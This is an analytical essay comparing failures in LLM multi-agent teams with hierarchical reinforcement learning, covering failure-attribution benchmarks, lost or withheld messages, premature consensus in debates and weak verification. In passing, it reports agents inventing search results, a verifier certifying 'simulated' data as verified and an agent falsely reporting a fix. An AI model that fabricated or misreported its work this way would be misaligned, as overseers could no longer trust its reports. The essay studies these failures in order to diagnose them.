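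The dataset defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Suppose one agent copies a sales figure from the wrong year, a second correctly calculates a growth rate from it, and a third reports the result. The failure becomes visible in the final report, but the decisive error is the first agent's copying of the wrong figure.

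Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or roughly 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the teams, so the labels, like the value of spawning, depend on an imagined run.

The definition leaves some room for disagreement. In the original version, the later steps are corrected too. This makes early mistakes more likely to count as decisive, because correct later work can rescue almost any run once the early mistake is fixed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes letting the team continue by itself after the correction. The team might then make a second mistake in some attempts but not in others, so a step could be decisive only part of the time. There is also evidence, covered in the section on checks, that many faults in Who&When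 begin before the labelled step.

The first results were poor. The best methods found the agent responsible for a failure 53.5 percent of the time and the step 14.2 percent of the time, but no single method achieved both. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it was given the whole run at once, but it then found the right step only about 9 percent of the time, which was worse than choosing at random. It was best at finding the step when it was given one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, but it then named the right agent only 32 percent of the time. A model given the whole run can judge which agent did the most damage, but tends to lose track of the exact step in a long text.

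The table compares these methods, in the version where the model did not know the correct answer to the task, with more recent results.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole run | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
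| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the wrong final answer and works backward through the steps whose information contributed to it. It then goes forward again and marks where an error began, passed on or was corrected. It searches separately for loops, because an agent that repeats itself may not pass any false information to the others. Finally, a language model judges whether repairing each of up to four candidates would have saved the run. Without the search for loops, step-level accuracy on the generated teams fell from 50.0 to 33.3 percent.

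The last three rows of the table show newer models given a direct prompt, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. These models match EMFA without its elaborate procedure, but their percentages correspond to about 63 generated runs and 28 Magentic-One runs. The best step accuracy on Magentic-One, 39.3 percent, corresponds to 11 of 28 runs, so the difference from EMFA's 32.8 percent could easily be due to chance. Jin and colleagues report step accuracies for *ReCast* that are 5.65 and 9.19 points above the strongest method they compared it with. EMFA's comparison does not include *ReCast*, so it is unclear which is ahead.

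A better model does not always improve EMFA. With three newer open models in place of GPT-4o, its accuracy on the generated teams' steps was only about 40 percent. Its developers may have adjusted the prompts to suit GPT-4o. If so, this is an example of the mismatch that can occur when someone replaces a model without changing its instructions.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models' internal activations contain more information about where errors occur than their answers do. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of small models. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6 percent of the generated runs, while the best of three prompts found it in 14.3 percent. But the probe, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled failures, so part of its advantage could come from learning where in a run the labelled errors usually fall.

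For debugging, these methods are more useful across many runs than on a single run. Even the early GPT-4o methods matched the human labels in identifying the web-browsing agent as the Magentic-One agent most often at fault. A developer could reasonably start with that agent, but one automatic diagnosis is weak evidence for rewriting an agent, because the best methods still miss the exact step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones.

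### What HRL can contribute

HRL has no method for explaining a single failed run, and usually does not need one. Its algorithms adjust a policy over thousands or millions of steps, so a wrong guess about the cause of one result tends to average out. But a developer who wants to know why a team of agents deleted the wrong file needs the cause of that particular failure, which averaging does not identify.

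HRL offers a way to divide blame between levels. A feudal worker has its own reward for reaching the subgoal, so if it succeeded and the task still failed, the manager probably chose a bad subgoal. If the worker missed the subgoal, either it performed badly or the subgoal was out of reach. M-GRPO's separate score for the subtask could help in the same way. A high subtask score with a wrong final answer would suggest that the orchestrator was at fault, provided the judge scored the subtask correctly.

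Simulated HRL tasks also make it easy to return to an earlier state and try something else. Developers can do this with an agent team if they save the conversation, the files and the state of every tool. They could then correct a suspected step and let the team continue, say, 20 times with the correction and 20 times without it. If the team succeeded 14 times with the correction and twice without it, the step mattered a great deal, though correcting it did not guarantee success. Developers could measure the value of spawning a subagent in the same way, by including the subagent in half of the continuations. This procedure requires many extra runs, and it works only where the state can be restored, so it cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent.

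## Messages that are lost, ignored or wrongly agreed with

In many failed runs, one agent had information that could have saved the task, but the agent that needed it never received it or didn't act on it. Five of MAST's failure modes cover such cases: loss of conversation history, conversation reset, information withholding, ignored input, and mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. Together they make up about 21 percent of all labels, and the mismatch alone accounts for 13.2 percent.

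### The phone agent and the username

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* illustrates withholding with a run of AppWorld. Each service agent can read the documentation for its own service, while the supervisor holds the user's personal details and passwords. The phone agent needed a username in a particular format to log in, but it never told the supervisor the format, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins failed repeatedly, and the team never completed the task.

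A single agent with the documentation and the user's details would have needed no message, so this failure exists only because the designers divided the information. The phone agent probably didn't recognize that the supervisor lacked something it needed, although the word "withholding" suggests a choice. Cemri and colleagues explain such failures in the same way. They also doubt that standard message formats would be enough to prevent them, because these agents already shared a framework and wrote to each other in ordinary language. A stricter format might well help with a login, though. A request form with a username field and a rule for what it accepts would have exposed the problem at the first attempt.

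Ishfaq and Melo cite earlier tests in which models scored above 80 percent on questions about a shared environment but below 40 percent on questions about what a partner knew. They tried to train a small model on the 39 cases they extracted from MAST, rewarding it for stating what the other agent knew or what the better action would have been. The training hardly changed the model's weights, and the trained and untrained versions passed the same two of 28 test items. It is therefore unclear whether such training would help.

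### Where the labels overlap

It is often hard to tell which of the five modes a run shows. In one HyperAgent run, the navigator, whose job is to find code, thought of a possible fix for a bug in Matplotlib but sent the planner only the code. The annotators labelled this as both withholding and disobeying a role, since nobody had asked the navigator for a fix. The remedies for these two failures are opposite, because sharing the fix would have taken the navigator even further outside its role, while keeping strictly to its role would have left it with no fix to share.

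A very similar failure occurred in a run on Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The navigator traced the bug to a function and wrote out a repair, but told the planner only which file and function were involved. The planner then began to investigate how to change the error handling. The annotators labeled this a mismatch between reasoning and action rather than withholding of information. If they often did so, withholding is more common than its 0.85 percent share of the labels suggests, and some of the 13.2 percent labeled as mismatches are also cases of withholding.

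The annotators labeled a third HyperAgent run as a case of lost history. The executor found that a test script needed LightGBM, a package that was missing. It rewrote the script to use a different model, discovered that another library was broken, and reinstalled that library. Then it told the planner that the team still had to install LightGBM. The annotators concluded that the latest exchanges had dropped out of the history. But the executor's report mentioned the reinstallation, which came after the rewrite, so it had not lost all of its recent history. It may have just written a poor summary.

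Ignored input is easier to recognize. In one run, the agents had to work out how long a painter needed to finish 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five rooms already done. One agent correctly calculated 49 hours for the remaining seven rooms, but then subtracted the 35 hours already worked and answered 14. Another agent's solution gave 49. The first agent reviewed that solution, claimed to find a calculation error, and gave 49 as the "corrected" result. It rated its confidence in this review at ten out of ten, but still submitted 14. The message had arrived intact, so a better channel between the agents would not have changed the answer.

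### Hiding information on purpose

HRL designers sometimes withhold information from a level deliberately. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, by Dayan and Hinton, makes this a design principle. It divides a maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and gives every area its own manager. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy can order a move in one of four directions or a search within the current area. It is told which of its four quarters the agent is in and which command, one of the same five, comes from the level above. It isn't told what command that level received. The level above is told whether its command succeeded and at what cost, but not how the lower level carried it out.

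Hiding information keeps the learning problem small. With four positions, five commands and five possible orders, a middle manager has to learn at most 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 values. If it also took account of the command one level higher, it would have to learn up to 500, and each further level would multiply that number by five.

Dayan and Hinton acknowledge two drawbacks. A lower level that doesn't know the larger task can sometimes miss a shortcut that its manager's instructions don't include. More seriously, a coarse view of the maze can leave out details that affect what happens next, which can make the problem impossible to solve. In their test, the trained system chose to go north from one square when south was better, because of how they had divided the maze. After a slow start, it still learned to find the goal much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

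### What a subtask can safely leave out

In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich calls the feudal method of hiding information unsafe because each level sees only part of the state and learning is not guaranteed to converge. He gives five conditions under which a MAXQ system can leave out part of the state without harm. His example is a taxi that has to collect a passenger at one of four places and take them to another.

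| Condition | What the system can leave out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask irrelevance | Facts that affect neither the progress nor the rewards of a subtask | The passenger's destination, while the taxi drives to a given place |
| Leaf irrelevance | Facts that do not change the expected reward of a single action | The whole state, for a move that always costs 1 |
| Result distribution irrelevance | Facts that do not change the state in which a subtask ends | The taxi's starting square, when the subtask is to collect the passenger |
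| Termination | The cost of what remains, if ending the subtask always ends the larger task | Anything after the delivery |
| Shielding | Values for states in which the subtask can never run | Delivery when no passenger is in the taxi |

The conditions are exact. For subtask irrelevance, let x stand for the facts that the system keeps and y for those it drops. Suppose the subtask takes some action j, which lasts N steps and leads to x′ and y′. The system can drop y if the action's reward does not depend on it and

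P(x′, y′, N | x, y, j) = P(x′, N | x, j) · P(y′ | y, j).

The dropped facts must not affect what happens to the facts that remain. The condition on results holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With discounting, the starting square matters because it affects how long the trip takes.

With all five abstraction conditions applied, the taxi system must learn 632 values, compared with 3,000 for an agent without a hierarchy and 14,000 for MAXQ without any abstraction. Dietterich proves that learning still converges to the recursively optimal policy, but this is the weaker of his two standards, and a robot that meets it can still choose the wrong door.

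The first condition gives the right result for the phone agent. Whether a login succeeds depends on the format the service expects, so the supervisor could not safely go without knowing it. But a developer could not easily have used the condition to prevent the failure. The taxi's state is a short list of variables that the designer can check one by one before training. An agent team has no such list, and the fact that turns out to matter may be one line in one service's documentation.

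### How much a poor subgoal representation costs

Information can also be lost from manager to worker. HIRO's subgoals refer to the position of the ant's body and limbs, but a manager that receives camera images cannot easily specify a whole target image. It needs a representation, a function that reduces each observation to a few numbers, and it sets subgoals in those numbers. If two different behaviors produce the same numbers, the manager cannot specify one rather than the other.

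A follow-up to HIRO puts a limit on what this can cost. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best manager that uses the representation with the best manager that could choose any behavior at all. The loss is the largest difference between their expected returns from any state. Suppose that for every behavior there is some subgoal that makes the worker do nearly the same thing, so that the probabilities of the resulting states differ by at most ε on a weighted average over the manager's c steps. The bound then simplifies to

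loss ≤ 2γ · R_max · ε / ((1 − γᶜ)(1 − γ)),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, positive or negative, for one step.

With γ = 0.99, c = 10 and R_max = 1, the factor multiplying ε is about 2,070. Returns in this example can range from −100 to 100, so the largest possible difference is 200. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most about 21, which is a useful guarantee. If ε is 0.1, the bound is about 207, which exceeds the largest possible difference and so guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore useful only if the representation preserves almost every behavior, although the actual loss may be far smaller than the bound.

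Nachum and colleagues turned the condition into a training objective and tested it on HIRO's ant tasks. Most other ways of learning a representation made no progress, and only theirs came close to the results of a system that received the ant's position directly. Using the whole observation as the subgoal loses no information, but it performed much worse than that system, presumably because the manager then had too much to specify. In a task where the ant had to push a block through a corridor, the learned representation responded mostly to the block's position, which determined the reward.

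### Why the match with HRL is partial at most

These ideas from HRL and the failures in agent teams both concern how information passes between levels, but the causes differ. In feudal learning and MAXQ, a designer decides what each level will know, and the decision holds for every run. A poor subgoal representation makes some requests impossible to express. In the phone agent's case, however, nobody had decided to keep the username format from the supervisor, and the agent could have stated it in one sentence. Withheld information is therefore a partial counterpart of unsafe abstraction.

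The same is true of lost history, whose nearest match is still an agent with an incomplete view of the state. A conversation reset is harder to match. HIRO's manager chooses each subgoal from the current state, so it has no conversation to restart by mistake. Ignored input partly resembles a worker disregarding its subgoal, which FeUdal Networks prevents with its linear map. But such a map would not have helped in the painter case, because the agent had responded to the other solution in detail.

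Multi-agent reinforcement learning with learned communication is a better comparison than HRL for withheld and ignored messages. Klissarov and colleagues list cooperative multi-agent learning as a field related to HRL, not as part of it. In some systems with learned communication, agents act side by side, and each learns whether to send a message and how to use those it receives. Cemri and colleagues cite two examples from 2018, by Jiang and Lu and by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar.

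Such agents can learn to stay silent when they should speak. Suppose one agent can see an obstacle and another cannot. A warning is useless until the second agent has learned to react to it, and the second agent has no reason to react until warnings reliably signal an obstacle. Training can therefore end with both agents ignoring the channel. This is much closer to withholding and ignored input in language-model teams than anything in HIRO is. However, unlike these agents, prompted language models start with a shared language, though they have had no training in when to use it with each other.

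### Reasons that do not match actions

The most common of the five modes, in which an agent's actions contradict its stated reasons, has no counterpart in an ordinary HRL policy. HIRO's worker, for example, gives no reasons for its movements.

A language model writes its reasoning before its action, and in most teams nothing in the software requires the action to follow from the reasoning, so the model can fail to act on its own conclusion. Two things in HRL look a little like this mismatch. A manager that is exploring will sometimes choose an option with a lower estimated value, but its algorithm makes it do so. A worker may also go north when its manager's subgoal is to the east, but that is a missed subgoal and involves two policies rather than a single model.

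A model's written reasoning may not determine its action. If the model would have made the same tool call whatever it wrote, better reasoning won't improve the call. Developers could test how much the written conclusion matters by changing it and sampling the next action again. An HRL system whose policies wrote out reasons could fail in the same way and be tested in the same way, because the failure depends on the written reasons rather than the hierarchy.

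### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

Agents can also exchange all their information and then agree too easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in debates, where several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. The questions came from eight datasets on finance, medicine, general knowledge, ethics, multi-step fact-finding and programming.

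In a typical debate, three, five or seven agents answered independently in the first round and stated how confident they were. From the second round on, they saw the other agents' answers, confidence and explanations. The debate stopped when they agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The study analyses the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

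Pitre and colleagues fixed six broad categories in advance and used language models to propose more specific labels from the traces. Three people also annotated 200 of the failures. The automatic labels matched their final judgements well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.91 for categories and 0.84 for specific labels. The table shows how many debates had at least one error of each kind. Its last two columns exclude programming and compare 2,277 failed debates with a sample of 500 successful ones.

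| Category | Typical error | All failed debates | Failed, no programming | Successful, no programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | Agents keep a wrong interpretation after someone corrects it | 95% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus and decision | Agents agree without checking | 83% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | A moderator picks the wrong answer | 53% | 53% | 14% |
| Tools and evidence | An agent relies on weak evidence | 45% | 38% | 39% |
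| Reasoning | An agent misreads the question | 43% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | An agent contributes nothing useful | 14% | 18% | 35% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, so Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends less on avoiding mistakes than on recovering from them. Premature consensus, in which agents converge early or follow the majority without checking the answer independently, appeared in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of the successful ones. Agents kept a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60 percent of the failed debates and 8 percent of the successful ones.

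The labelling accounts for part of these gaps. For the failed debates, the model was told that the debate had failed and was asked why. For the successful ones, it did not know the outcome and was allowed to report no errors. Knowing that the final answer was wrong makes it easier to call an agreement premature.

A smaller comparison in the same study avoids this problem. It uses 304 debates in pairs, with one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and the labelling model was not told which was which. The model found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers, so the difference between failed and successful debates practically disappeared. This comparison has its own bias, because the researchers preferred debates of at least three rounds, which left out many quick agreements. Two separate labelling runs also agreed on premature consensus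 in only 81 percent of the debates. Despite these limits, it is the fairer test. The study shows that agents often agree without checking, but not that this is the usual cause of failure.

### What changes in the second round

Errors were most frequent in the second round, when the agents first read each other's answers. Mistakes in reasoning and interpretation occurred mainly in the first round, consensus errors increased in the second, and failed corrections made up more of the errors in later rounds. Pitre and colleagues therefore recommend checking evidence and preserving disagreement before the agents agree on an answer.

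The timing is plausible but partly a result of the method. Agents that have not seen each other's answers cannot follow the majority, so most consensus errors could not occur in the first round. Every debate in the sample reached a second round, but fewer reached a third or fourth, so there were fewer chances for errors in those later rounds.

Agreement seems to be better evidence when the agents reach it independently. Debates that ended after one round were right about 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for longer ones, though easy questions surely account for much of the difference. The agents' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by about ten points to 89 out of 100 in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by about six points to 93 in those that ended with a right one.

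Despite these errors, the debates corrected the group's answer more often than they made it wrong. In 21 percent of them, the group began with a wrong majority and finished with the right answer, while only 4 percent went from a right majority to a wrong answer. Corrections outnumbered new errors in five of the six non-programming datasets. The exception was ethics, where 3 percent of debates went from wrong to right and 12 percent from right to wrong. Some of the corrections probably replaced a missing answer rather than a wrong one, since agents sometimes gave no definite answer at first.

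### Retrieval, team size and hierarchy

Pitre and colleagues tested what reduces these failures by comparing teams that differed in one respect and answered the same questions. Retrieval, which gave the agents supporting documents, had by far the largest effect. On two sets of multi-step questions, it cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Premature consensus became rarer overall but made up a larger share of the remaining failures. The agents without documents had to rely on what they remembered, so this result is more informative about the value of evidence than about how agents should talk to each other.

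Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger groups more often overruled a minority that had been right from the start. With three agents, such a minority won in 8 percent of debates and lost in 11 percent. With seven, it won in 2.5 percent and lost in 18 percent, so its chance of winning fell from about 41 to 12 percent. A lone dissenter faces two opponents in the small group and up to six in the large one, which may explain most of the change.

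In the hierarchical debates, a supervisor asked follow-up questions, gave guidance and made the final decision if necessary. The agents switched back and forth between answers less often than they did without a supervisor, but they failed about as often. Assigning explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect. None of these changes to the team significantly altered how often the agents reached consensus prematurely.

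The agents were mostly small open models, such as Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, although some teams included larger ones with up to 120 billion. Stronger models might keep a correct answer more often. The study also covers only debates, in which every agent works on the same question and sees all the answers. Agents therefore have little to withhold, and poor sharing of information appeared in only 29 of the 3,211 failures. When an orchestrator delegates different subtasks, agents have fewer occasions to agree with each other, and there are more opportunities for information to go missing.

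### Agreement without a counterpart in HRL

HRL has no equivalent of agents agreeing under the influence of peers, because its workers do not debate each other. Only one policy is active at each level of the feudal maze, and HIRO has a single worker. A system with several options runs them one at a time, and each option has no information about what another would have done. Such a system also loses variety when one option takes over the whole task, but this happens because rewards change its policies over many runs, whereas debating agents can lose variety in a single exchange while their weights stay fixed.

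The same thing can happen under an orchestrator if the subagents can read each other's findings. Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ArcticSwarm* with teams of up to 16 subagents doing web research. The orchestrator assigns the searches, and the subagents post what they find on a shared board. For each task, the orchestrator decides whether the subagent may read the board or only post to it.

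With the open model Qwen 3.5-27B, the full system answered 82.6 percent of 830 research questions correctly. When every subagent could read the board, accuracy fell by 3.8 points, and the share of runs in which the team kept a wrong first candidate as its final answer rose from 22.3 to 32.2 percent. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than the labels in the debate study, because Yoon and colleagues changed the subagents' access and measured the result. It also shows that the problem is not limited to debates or the smallest models.

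In about 15 percent of the isolated search tasks, the orchestrator's instructions named a candidate that was already on the board, so the subagent learned of it despite the isolation. Both *ArcticSwarm* and the feudal maze hide information on purpose. Dayan and Hinton did it to give each level less to learn, while *ArcticSwarm* does it to keep subagents from abandoning other candidates before anyone has looked into them.

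## Checks that miss errors

A verifier has to read another agent's work to judge it, so it can accept a wrong answer as easily as an agent in a debate can. HRL mostly avoids this problem because it uses a formula, not another agent, to check whether the worker has reached its subgoal.

### Measured and reported success

*MGHRL* (2019), a system for simulated robot arms, uses a typical check. The manager names a position for the gripper, and the worker succeeds if

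‖g − s‖ < l,

where g is the subgoal, s is the gripper's position and l is a threshold chosen by the designer. Success earns the worker a reward of 0 and anything else earns −1. The software takes s directly from the simulator, so the worker has no way of misreporting it.

Such a check can still be too narrow. If l is 5 centimetres, a gripper that stops 4 centimetres from a cup passes but may be unable to pick it up. A gripper that dropped the cup on the way also passes, because the formula uses only position. In both cases the measurement is accurate, but the designer chose the wrong thing to measure. The manager observes the new state before choosing the next subgoal, so it may detect the dropped cup.

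An orchestrator often has only a written report. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes a HyperAgent run on a Matplotlib bug in which the executor stated that the output it was showing was just an example. Although this was evidence that something was wrong, the planner thanked the executor for running the test and carried on as if the test had passed. In the Flask run, by contrast, another agent exposed the editor's false report by running a test.

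### Shallow checks

MAST's verification failures, not counting premature termination, make up 17.3 percent of all labels. Some are missing or incomplete checks, and others are checks that passed a wrong result.

Some of the missing checks would have taken very little work. In one AG2 run, the agents knew eight quiz scores and had to find a ninth that made the average 70. They counted ten scores instead of nine and answered 130, when the right answer was 60. Averaging 130 with the eight known scores gives about 78, which would have exposed the mistake.

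Other checks take place but test too little. A chess program written by ChatDev compiled and passed its review phases but had bugs when run because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. MetaGPT wrote a chess program whose published tests try one legal move each for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king, but no illegal moves. A program that allowed every move would pass them all.

Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers only checked whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for a thorough review. Compilation is as exact a test as the distance formula in *MGHRL*, but a bad result can pass either one. Both fields therefore share the same failure, a measured check that is too narrow.

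The next table shows how often each fault occurred in 100 runs with open models.

| Failure mode | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No or incomplete verification | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Incorrect verification | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |

ChatDev had far fewer of these faults than MetaGPT when both used GPT-4o or Qwen, but more when both used CodeLlama. Its separate checking phases therefore apparently help only if the model doing the checking is good enough.

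Poor checking does not always lead to failure, since a bad check does no harm when there is no error to catch. In the smaller set of GPT-4o runs, the reported rates imply incorrect verification in four of 22 successful runs and ten of 38 failed ones, and missing or incomplete verification in three runs of each group. The annotating model was not given the runs' outcomes, but the counts are small.

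### The extra check in ChatDev

The main evidence that better checking helps is an experiment with ChatDev. According to the body of the paper, adding a check against the task's overall objective raised success by 15.6 percentage points. The appendix attributes the same gain to the workflow change described earlier, which made the end of the workflow depend on the chief technology officer's approval. That change also gave the programmer more rounds to fix mistakes, which may have mattered more than what the reviewers checked.

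The gain could also be due to chance. It is five more successes on 32 tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about 12 points if the runs are independent. On HumanEval the score rose by only 1.9 points, or about three more problems out of 164. A better test would give two versions of ChatDev the same number of extra rounds, with one checking only that the program runs and the other checking it against the user's request.

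### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

Labels such as "incorrect verification" describe the end of a failure. To find where each failure began, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs in full, 88 from Who&When and seven from MAST's human-labelled traces. Claude followed a written protocol with 38 fields to record the earliest fault that led to each failure, how it spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

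In the Who&When runs, the median fault began 18 percent of the way through, and the median delay before the failure became visible was another 67 percent of the run. The most common origin, in 42 percent of all 95 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information to make a better one. In another 26 percent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never carried out.

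In 68 runs (72 percent), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

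A problem was flagged in 29 runs (31 percent), but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an orchestrator noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan based on the same false belief. The loop then returned in a slightly different form.

The two kinds of team in Who&When failed quite differently.

| | Magentic-One (29 runs) | Generated teams (59 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The fault began with something made up | 7% | 39% |
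| The fault entered while the task was being set up | 0% | 20% |
| The trace contained evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| Somebody or something flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |

In the generated teams, the orchestrator sometimes passed on a garbled task or a different one. A verifier that received the same wrong task could then approve a correct answer to the wrong question. Magentic-One had a higher rate of contrary evidence, probably in part because its runs were much longer and so contained more text in which to find it.

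The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of the 95 runs. The underlying faults were 16 wrong decisions, 16 inventions, six bad handovers, four misread observations and two defective instructions. These faults need different checks. For example, a verifier has to look for the search in the trace to catch an invented search result, and has to go back to the user's original request to catch a bad handover.

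Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have caught each fault. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74 percent of runs, more than any other safeguard they considered. Returning the agent to a saved state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the team would probably have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule. These results are judgements, because nobody reran the teams with the safeguards in place.

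### What the sample and the annotator can establish

The finding that no response fully removed an error is largely a result of how the study selected its cases. Every run in the sample failed, and the record describes a fault that lasted long enough to cause the failure. If a team had corrected its only serious error, the run would probably have succeeded and never entered the sample. The finding doesn't show that agents can't correct their errors, and the study contains evidence that they can. In 11 runs, Claude placed the fault later than the human annotators had, and in most of those the agents had repaired the human-labelled error before a different one caused the failure.

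The high rate of neglected evidence has a similar limitation. There are no successful runs for comparison, and agents that succeed may also ignore much of what they read. As in the debate study, the annotating model was also not blinded to the runs' failure, which can make a passing remark look like a clear warning.

Wang and colleagues did not report checking Claude's records against human readings made with the same protocol. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 records. The best outside check is the human label for the decisive step in each Who&When run. Claude placed the origin of the fault at the labelled step in 40 of 88 runs, before it in 37 and after it in 11. Random mistakes would probably have fallen before and after the label about equally often, so the excess of earlier steps is unlikely to be only noise. Part of the excess comes from the protocol, which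 asks for the first fault rather than the decisive one. The claim that many faults begin before the labelled step is fairly well supported, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Results from another setting suggest that neglected evidence may not be the usual problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* studied single agents investigating computer outages. The agents seldom ignored relevant evidence in their context. More often, they had never fetched the evidence they needed. The study used mostly newer models, and an outage investigation involves far more data than any agent can read, so both findings may be right for their own tasks. An independent judge that reads only the trace would help when agents neglect evidence, but not when they never looked for it.

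In both studies, agents' early beliefs were hard to change. When agents in the outage study received the same information in a better order, the proportion of problems they solved in most attempts rose by 14 to 70 percent, depending on the model. The order would have mattered much less if the agents had revised their beliefs properly.

### Crashes that look like agents' mistakes

One finding by Wang and colleagues comes from a simple text search, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When (45 percent), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had given. The search found no such crashes in the 126 runs by generated teams.

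Human labelers blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21. Those labels may still be right, because the web surfer may already have made a serious mistake. In eight runs, Wang and colleagues themselves recorded a software fault as a second, independent problem. But nobody knows how many of the teams would have recovered if their runs had continued.

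MAST has no failure mode for these crashes, since its labels describe what agents do. The crashes also affect the tests of automatic blame described earlier, because a method can score a point for naming the web surfer in a run where the software wrote the answer. Anyone who builds such a dataset should mark these runs separately.

### Verifiers that think like the solver

An agent team often uses one model for several roles, so the verifier may be the same model that did the work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much this matters with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured the usefulness of a verifier by its gain:

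gain = P(correct | accepted) − P(correct)

The gain from a verifier is how much more often the answers it accepts are right, compared with all the solver's answers. Suppose a solver is right 60 percent of the time and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30 percent of the wrong ones, about 82 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 70 percent of the wrong ones, only 66 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 6 points.

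Verification helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family. When the verifier and solver were different models, the verifier accepted more wrong answers if the solver's solutions resembled its own.

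Self-checking may help only a little because a model can overlook a mistake for the same reason that it made it. But the gain is also small partly because some models had already caught some of their mistakes while solving the problem, which left fewer for a second check to find. Models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families went back over their own work in 96 and 73 percent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for two older families.

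Verifiers helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions of fact. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact requires nearly the same knowledge as supplying it. A verifier without a search tool is therefore poor at catching invented facts.

Evidence supports using a different model as the reviewer, although no study isolates the effect of doing so. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52.2 percent when they came from the same model and between 37 and 46 percent when they came from different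 models.

But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. The experiment also used planted errors, so it can't show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. Song had no raw output from the same-model reviews, which makes that half of the comparison harder to check.

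*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared a panel of models with a single model that judged its own candidate answers. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the solver, the panel did better on all seven benchmarks. The paper concludes that a model cannot judge its own answers, but the panel differed from the single judge in both size and model family, so it might have done better only because it had more members.

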